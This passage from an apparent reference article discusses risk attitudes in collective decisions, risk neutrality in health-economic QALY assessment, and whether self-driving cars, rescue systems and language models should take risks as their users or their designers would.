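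A made-up example shows the trouble with risk-inclined attitudes. Two people each prefer an even chance of 5 or 0 to a certain 2.6. The decision-maker can give each of them 2.6, or toss one coin to decide which of them gets 5 and which gets nothing. Both prefer the coin toss, but it is certain to produce a lower total, 5 instead of 5.2, and to give all of it to one person instead of sharing it equally.

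Shared caution doesn't always lead to this conflict. The ten patients who all preferred Treatment 1 would lose more years in total if they got it, but they would share the loss equally, so the second condition doesn't rule out following their wishes. In Buchak's theory, though, shared caution can lead to the conflict. Mogensen describes two people with the same cautious risk function who both prefer one lottery to another, although both lotteries give the same total whichever ticket comes up. If the other lottery gave slightly more to whoever does worse, it would be certain to produce a higher and more equally shared total, and both people could still prefer the first.

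Differences in caution can cause the conflict too, as another made-up case shows. One person is risk-neutral, and the other has the risk function r(p) = p² from the first section. A coin toss determines how well each of two policies works:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal policy | 10.1 each | 4.1 each |
| Unequal policy | 14 for the neutral person, 6 for the cautious one | 2 for the neutral person, 6 for the cautious one |

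The neutral person averages 8 under the unequal policy and 7.1 under the equal one. The cautious person gets 6 for certain under the unequal policy, while the equal policy is worth 4.1 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.6 to them. So both prefer the unequal policy, although the equal one produces a higher total whichever way the coin lands. If the decision-maker assigned both people the same neutral or averse attitude, this particular conflict would disappear.

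This example also shows why one might reject the second condition. In effect, the neutral person is insuring the cautious one, which slightly lowers the total. People often buy insurance on such terms, and it would be strange to forbid a policy-maker to arrange it for two people who both want it. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat acknowledge that a duty to defer to known attitudes could undermine their argument. The argument is stronger when the attitudes are unknown and the decision-maker has to assign some, but even then it doesn't settle whether to assign caution or neutrality.

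According to Richard Pettigrew's blog post *What we together risk* (2021), they also defend a more specific rule that someone choosing for two people should choose as the more risk-averse of them would. Pettigrew accepts this for a climb on Skye, when bad weather came in and he wanted to turn back but his friend wanted to go on. If the friend had been forced to decide for both, he should have chosen to turn back. But Pettigrew rejects the rule for his own choice between a job in Bristol and one in Paris. His partner was keener to gamble on Paris, and it would have been permissible for her or him to choose either city for the two of them. Pettigrew suggests that the cases differ because the climb could have caused injury, whereas Paris could at worst have been somewhat less enjoyable.

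Even when harm is possible, the most cautious person doesn't always get a veto. In Pettigrew's third case, 4.5 million people want to replace coal plants with nuclear ones, and half a million people who are more cautious object. Everyone agrees on how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Pettigrew thinks building the nuclear plants would be acceptable, though he admits he has no theory that explains his verdicts on all three cases. If those verdicts are right, cautious attitudes deserve special weight when harm is possible, but not enough to settle every choice for a large population.

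### Neutrality in health economics

Public bodies that assess treatments, such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in the United Kingdom, choose for very large populations and commonly measure the benefits in QALYs. To obtain the quality weights, researchers describe states of health using a standard set of questions, for instance about mobility, pain and anxiety. They often then ask time trade-off questions, such as how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If the answer is seven, a year in that state gets a weight of 0.7. Both options in the question are certain, so the respondent's attitude to risk doesn't affect the weight.

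When a treatment has uncertain effects, analysts go by its expected QALYs. Thoma argues that this is inconsistent with the purpose of the weights. The analysts defer to people, at least on average, about how bad each state of health is, but then impose risk neutrality on them. Suppose that one treatment adds 2 QALYs for certain, and another that costs the same has an even chance of adding 5 or none. Analysts using the standard method would favour the second, with an expected 2.5 QALYs, even if every patient would prefer the first.

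Her real-world example is a 1997 study by Cher, Miyamoto and Lenert of benign prostatic hyperplasia, a non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate. They compared surgery with watchful waiting for an otherwise healthy, sexually active man of 70. Surgery carries immediate risks, but if it succeeds it relieves the symptoms and may spare him a more dangerous operation later. Waiting avoids these risks, and the condition may improve by itself. Surgery came out ahead when the researchers used time trade-off weights and assumed risk neutrality, but watchful waiting came out ahead when they assumed mild to moderate risk aversion, because the immediate dangers of surgery then counted for more.

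A health service that funded only surgery on the basis of the first result would impose it on men who would rather wait. The study models one kind of patient, with surgery as it was in the 1990s, and can't show how many men are cautious enough to prefer waiting. But it shows that assuming risk neutrality can change which treatment an analyst recommends, and that a patient's caution need not be extreme to reverse the result.

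One of the defences of neutrality Thoma considers is that it corrects irrational preferences, but as she argued against debiasing, the axioms of expected utility theory don't require neutrality about value. She thinks the best argument that rationality requires it is that someone who regularly refuses small bets with a positive expected gain will almost certainly end up poorer in the long run. Thoma doubts that this applies to serious illness, because people don't face life-changing operations many times. A health service does make such decisions for thousands of people at once, but she denies that this makes the risk to each of them irrelevant.

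Another defence appeals to a division of labour. Health economists already leave goals such as equality to politicians, so perhaps politicians can deal with risk too. If a risk attitude is a way of pursuing health, as on Buchak's view, this makes little sense, because there is no separate goal to hand over. If people value or disvalue chances for their own sake, someone else could in principle weigh the risks later. But the economists have the information about those risks, so they would still have to supply it.

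Thoma also rejects the idea that risk neutrality is a fair compromise between cautious and daring people. She argues that if several attitudes to risk are rational, assuming neutrality isn't unbiased. Cautious and daring attitudes don't cancel out either, because most of the evidence suggests that caution is more common, including about health. She doesn't think that being simpler to apply is a good enough reason to assume neutrality when the assumption changes which treatments people get, especially as some of the alternatives are simple too.

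Some of this also counts against Buchak's default. A health service can survey the people it serves, and the most cautious reasonable attitude is unlikely to be typical of them. If they are moderately cautious, assuming that attitude would be just as much of an imposition as the other default. An agency that doesn't know people's attitudes only because it hasn't asked should ask before it adopts either default.

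### Ways to take risk into account

Thoma argues that the standard gamble, an existing method that asks about risk, doesn't solve the problem. In a standard gamble, people compare living in some state of health for certain with a gamble between full health and death. If they are indifferent when the chance of full health is 90%, the state gets a weight of 0.9. But a cautious person might insist on 90% even if a time trade-off question would give the state a weight of 0.7. The higher weight makes the illness look milder than the person thinks, because it combines their view of the illness with their dislike of gambling. It may still predict their choice between very similar gambles, but it is unreliable for other gambles and misleading for choices without risk.

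Thoma prefers to measure quality of life and attitudes to risk separately and combine them afterwards. Cher and colleagues did this with risk-adjusted QALYs. They kept the time trade-off weights but made an improvement in quality of life count for less the healthier the patient already was, so that bad outcomes weigh more heavily in a gamble. With a square-root adjustment, for example, an improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 would count for about 0.19 and one from 0.7 to 0.9 for about 0.11.

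Lakdawalla and Phelps (2020), in *Health Technology Assessment with Risk Aversion in Health*, developed this into a general framework that includes the standard method as a special case. In their model, the amount worth paying for a given improvement rises with the severity of the illness, potentially tenfold. Paying more for severe illness makes sense for people who are buying insurance and don't yet know how ill they will be. It is harder to justify by risk aversion alone when two people are already ill and each would certainly benefit, because neither faces a gamble.

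Thoma noted in her 2025 paper that these models have had very little uptake. They are also harder to use than the standard method and leave out attitudes to risk about length of life. They would therefore not help the patient choosing between Treatments 1 and 2, whose quality of life is the same either way.

Analysts could use such models to estimate the population's average risk attitude and apply it. That would be closer to what people want than risk neutrality, but it would still override the attitudes of anyone unusually cautious or daring. Analysts could instead test whether a recommendation changes across the range of reasonable attitudes. When it does, as in the prostate study, Thoma suggests funding more than one treatment and letting patients decide with their doctors. Makins recommends more choice for the same reason. But offering several treatments can be expensive, and patients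 can have too many options to consider.

Thoma's simplest proposal is to keep calculating expected QALYs but also publish the risks to individual patients. NICE already requires estimates of how likely a treatment is to be the most cost-effective for the population as a whole, but neither NICE nor its American counterpart, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, requires analysts to report how widely results could vary for a single patient. For the prostate operation, analysts would report both the average benefit of surgery and the chance that it leaves a man worse off. Policy-makers could then depart from the risk-neutral recommendation if they thought a typical patient would refuse the gamble. She thinks it is more democratic for policy-makers to make that judgement than for analysts to build it into the method.

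## Artificial agents that take risks for people

When people drive their own cars, each driver decides how much risk to take. A company that writes the software for self-driving cars decides this in advance for every car it sells, much as a health authority does for its patients. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks what attitude to risk artificial agents should have. She means machines that make decisions without continuous human input but can't bear moral responsibility, such as self-driving cars, trading programs and robot nurses. She treats them as moral proxies, which decide on behalf of a human agent. The moral proxy problem is that it's often unclear which human agent that is.

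A machine could act for a low-level agent, someone who would have faced the choice if there were no machine, such as a car owner or a local authority that sends out rescue teams. Or it could act for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who decides how a large number of machines will behave. If a machine acts for a low-level agent, its designers should consider each choice by itself and ask what that agent would do. If it acts for a high-level agent, they should consider all the similar choices together and ask which programming has the best results overall.

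This often makes no difference in practice when machines affect one another. For example, every owner of a self-driving car gains if the cars coordinate to prevent traffic jams, so owners have reason to accept the rule a regulator would choose. But Thoma argues that when choices involve risk, what is right in one case may not be right in a thousand, even if the machines don't affect one another.

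### How designers build in risk neutrality

Designers usually start with an objective function, which scores each possible outcome by how well it serves the machine's goals. The function for a self-driving car might reward speed and low fuel use and penalise accidents, weighting each by how much it matters. The designers then program or train the machine to choose the action with the highest expected score. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI defines a rational agent in much the same terms.

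Suppose a machine's only goal is to save lives, and it scores one point for each. Saving one person for certain scores 1, while an even chance of saving three has an expected score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the machine gambles. It would do so at any chance of saving the three better than one in three. The designers meant only to count every life equally, but they have also made the machine risk-neutral about lives.

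Designers could avoid this by letting the score reflect caution as well as value, as expected utility theory allows. If the score were the square root of the number of lives saved, for example, the gamble would score only about 0.87 and the machine would choose the safe option. But designers normally intend the score to measure how much the outcomes are worth.

Many recent language models also choose by expected value, though nobody gives them a separate objective function for each decision. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. In six families, the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often. Most of the older models also calculated the expected value, but they were more likely to set it aside because of the details of a situation.

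The trend has exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral with $10 at stake, but gave up about 8% of the expected sum for certainty with $10 million at stake. The experiment doesn't show whether this was pure risk aversion.

### One rescue and a hundred rescues

Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. The team would save one person for certain at Accident 1, while at Accident 2 it would have a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise save nobody. Nothing else of moral importance differs. A risk-neutral machine chooses Accident 2. Thoma thinks that many people would choose Accident 1, even with time to reflect, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For readers who disagree, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. The gamble still saves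 slightly more people in expectation, 1.02 against 1, but it's hard to see what would be wrong with choosing to save one person for certain.

Now suppose a designer settles 100 of these choices at once, at the original 50% odds. The outcomes are independent, and the machine must choose the same way each time. The safe rule saves 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average. The gamble saves fewer people than the safe rule only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%. (Thoma says only that this probability is under 0.5%. The 0.04% figure is this reference's own calculation, as are the figures below for a cautious designer and for the 34% variant.) She concludes that the safe rule would be unreasonably cautious here, and that a machine acting for a high-level agent should be risk-neutral in each choice.

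A designer needn't be risk-neutral to agree. For a single rescue, a designer who follows Buchak's theory with the cautious risk function r(p) = p² scores the gamble at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and prefers the certain 1. For 100 rescues taken together, a very bad total is so unlikely that the same designer scores the gamble at about 141, against 100 for the safe rule.

Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, had already argued that people who apply Buchak's theory to extended courses of action will choose approximately as expected utility theory recommends. Wilkinson (2021), in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that such arguments don't defeat theories that allow risk aversion. That dispute is about whether someone who faces risks one at a time has to think of them together, whereas the designer settles all 100 at once.

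In his 1963 paper *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson called it a fallacy to refuse a favourable bet but accept a long enough series of such bets. No one has to be inconsistent in this way in Thoma's example, because a human rescuer refuses the single gamble and a designer accepts the series.

The argument is much weaker at 34%, the variant in which caution is most persuasive in a single case. Over 100 rescues, the gamble then saves 102 people on average, and it does worse than the safe rule about 46% of the time. Reducing that chance to 1% takes roughly 27,000 rescues, or 270 years for a service that faces 100 such choices a year. The cautious designer would stick to the safe rule for up to about 1,600 rescues. Thoma does say that the high-level agent must control sufficiently many choices, but how many are enough depends on how much better the gamble is.

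The outcomes also have to be independent. Suppose success at Accident 2 depends on new equipment that either works everywhere or fails everywhere, with even odds. A hundred gambles would then save either 300 people or nobody, and repeating the choice would not reduce the risk. Machines that run the same software could easily share such a fault, and a cautious regulator could reasonably prefer saving 100 people for certain.

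Thoma's second case involves smaller risks that come up more often. A self-driving car approaches a person who is stumbling at the side of the road. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such choices, staying in the lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

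A car company decides on that scale because all its cars follow the same program. Developers of language models may be in a similar position. According to *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026), most models kept their relative level of caution across tasks as different as steering a drone and allocating clinical care. If so, a developer who makes a model cautious in one use probably makes it cautious in many.

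### Acting for users or for designers

If machines act for their users, Thoma thinks they must be able to act as cautiously as their users would. Some philosophers already argue that owners of self-driving cars should be able to adjust the cars' ethical settings, and by her argument the cars should have risk settings too. Designers who don't want to offer settings could ask people what they would do in single cases and build in the typical answers, which would sometimes be cautious. If designers know nothing about their users' attitudes to risk, Thoma suggests Buchak's cautious default. If machines act for designers or regulators, they should be risk neutral.

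Adjustable risk settings look technically possible, at least for language models. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes a method in which developers survey a user or company, fit a utility function to the answers, and train the model on the choices that function implies. A model might also infer the setting without a survey. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) reports that in simpler tasks models can tell from a description of a person whether that person is risk-averse or risk-seeking. But this would give the wrong setting to anyone whose attitude to risk is unusual for people who fit their description.

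Without a setting, models differ in how they choose for people. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine models to choose for a human by estimating what that person would prefer. Five were more cautious than when they chose for themselves. Kimi K3 changed most. It would accept about 7.8 certain tokens in place of a gamble worth ten on average when choosing for a human, compared with 9.6 when choosing for itself. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, made no meaningful distinction. The five may have assumed that people tend to be cautious, which is closer to applying a default than to deferring to a particular person.

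Thoma finds liberal neutrality a promising reason for artificial agents to follow their users' attitudes to risk. Reasonable people disagree about risk, so perhaps neither governments nor technology companies should impose one attitude on everybody. Users are also more closely involved in any harm. They decide whether to use the machine, often have to supervise it, and may see someone die and have to live with the memory. Feeling responsible for a choice they would have rejected is a considerable burden.

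People seem to care about keeping control. In the hiring and forecasting experiments in *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), participants delegated too little even when they knew the agent would do better. They were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person, so distrust of machines doesn't explain their reluctance. But wanting to control a decision doesn't give anyone a right to control it, especially when other people bear the risk.

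For the same reason, Thoma doesn't rely on the common complaint that fixed settings are paternalistic. Imposing a choice on people is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make, which is the point in dispute. In *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, a seminar talk that preceded the chapter, she also said that we don't usually call it paternalism to stop someone from harming others. She thought there might still be something paternalistic about imposing an unfamiliar risk attitude on users, but that this objection assumes the machine acts for them.

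The main reason to take the designers' perspective is that they do settle all these choices together. To build cautious cars, they would have to disregard extra deaths that they can foresee. Thoma also cites an argument from luck by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin. Whether a car gets into a dangerous situation depends partly on chance, so it seems unfair to blame only the unlucky owners. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would hold all the users of that type of car responsible together. Thoma points out that holding the manufacturer responsible would also avoid the unfairness, and it would then be natural to frame the decision as the manufacturer faces it. The drawback is that companies and governments gain control over choices that many separate people used to make.

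Thoma thinks that if designers' and users' points of view call for different programming, it is hard to maintain the popular view that they share responsibility for what machines do. If cautious cars kill more people overall, the designers can protest that they only built what users wanted. If a risk-neutral rescue centre saves nobody when it could have saved someone, the local authority using it can protest that the choice made sense only as part of a policy. Each has a fair claim to have the decision framed from their own point of view, and one program can't satisfy both. Thoma doesn't think they can negotiate a compromise, because they would first have to agree on which decision they are negotiating about.

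This may be too pessimistic. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) draw a similar distinction between AI agents that copy their users' risk attitudes and tools whose attitudes the developers set or tightly constrain. They also ask how far the range of attitudes should be limited, which suggests a way to combine the two. Designers could use aggregate results to set the limits and let users choose within them. In the rescue case, caution saves an average of two fewer lives per 100 rescues when the gamble has a 34% chance of success, and 50 fewer when it has a 50% chance, so a designer could allow caution at 34% and forbid it at 50%. Someone would still have to decide how many lives the users' freedom is worth, but the designer would be responsible only for the limits and the user only for the choice within them.

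### The same argument in health policy

In a short version of the chapter for the general public, Thoma allows that the right level may vary by context. Her later work on health suggests that the right level could depend on who bears the risk.

In her 2025 paper, Thoma returns to the choice between Treatment A, which gives a patient 2 QALYs for certain, and Treatment B, which gives an even chance of 5 QALYs or none. She supposes that a policy-maker has to fund one of them for 10,000 patients. A would produce 20,000 QALYs in total and B an expected 25,000, with practically no chance that B would produce fewer than A. Some health economists conclude from such cases that the risks to individual patients cancel out and need not concern the policy-maker.

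Thoma disagrees, because only the risk to the total cancels out. Each patient still has an even chance of gaining nothing from Treatment B, and about 5,000 of them will gain nothing. If all the patients are cautious enough to prefer Treatment A, a policy-maker who chooses Treatment B gives every one of them the option they would have refused. If the health of the population matters because the health of individuals does, a high total doesn't show that the policy-maker may ignore how those individuals feel about risk. If it matters apart from them, the policy-maker is treating people as "mere vessels for health", which Thoma rejects.

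This is hard to reconcile with the chapter, where a near-certain gain in the total was decisive for a high-level agent. A policy-maker who decides for 10,000 patients is also a high-level agent. The chapter leaves open whether machines should act for high-level agents, so Thoma could say that they shouldn't in matters of health. But she also wrote that neutrality is the only reasonable approach once one considers enough similar choices together, and her reply about the 10,000 patients is a good reason to doubt that claim. She doesn't discuss the chapter in the later paper.

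Much of the conflict between the examples comes from a difference in who bears the risk. The patients bear the risk of Treatment B themselves. In the lane-changing case, a pedestrian and the occupants of another car are in danger, while the user is safe either way. The policy-maker overrides the attitudes of the people at risk, but an agent that overrides the user's caution about the number of deaths does not, because the user isn't one of them.

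The people in danger have reason to want the neutral rule, however cautious they are. Suppose you are equally likely to be any of the three people in the lane-changing case. Your chance of dying is 0.1% (a third of 0.3%) if the car stays in its lane and about 0.07% (two thirds of 0.1%) if it changes lanes. When the only possible outcomes are living and dying, even a cautious person has no reason to prefer the greater chance of dying. Similarly, if you are equally likely to be any of the four people the team might save in the rescue case, your chance of rescue is 25% under the safe rule and 37.5% under the gamble. In the 34% variant, the gamble is still slightly better for you, at 25.5%.

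Thoma doesn't make this argument, and she writes that a risk-averse user wouldn't endorse a risk-neutral rule. But users are also pedestrians and passengers, and in those roles they should endorse it. The argument depends on their not knowing which position they will be in. The person at Accident 1 could object to the gamble because it gives up their certain rescue. The argument also doesn't extend to the 10,000 patients, who can rationally prefer a certain gain of 2 QALYs to an even chance of 5 or 0.

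The case for neutrality is good when a machine puts strangers at risk, but much weaker when its users bear the risk themselves. A company that put each of a million customers' savings into a different risky investment could almost certainly make them richer in total. But many would lose money that they had good reason to keep safe, and the average gain would not justify those losses to them. A program that invests people's savings should therefore let each user choose how much risk to take. (Thoma notes that neutrality may suit even a cautious user when the risks are small and come up very often, as they can in trading.) If a self-driving car has to weigh its passenger's safety against a pedestrian's, the passenger can ask the designers to respect their caution about their own life, but has no similar claim about the pedestrian's life.
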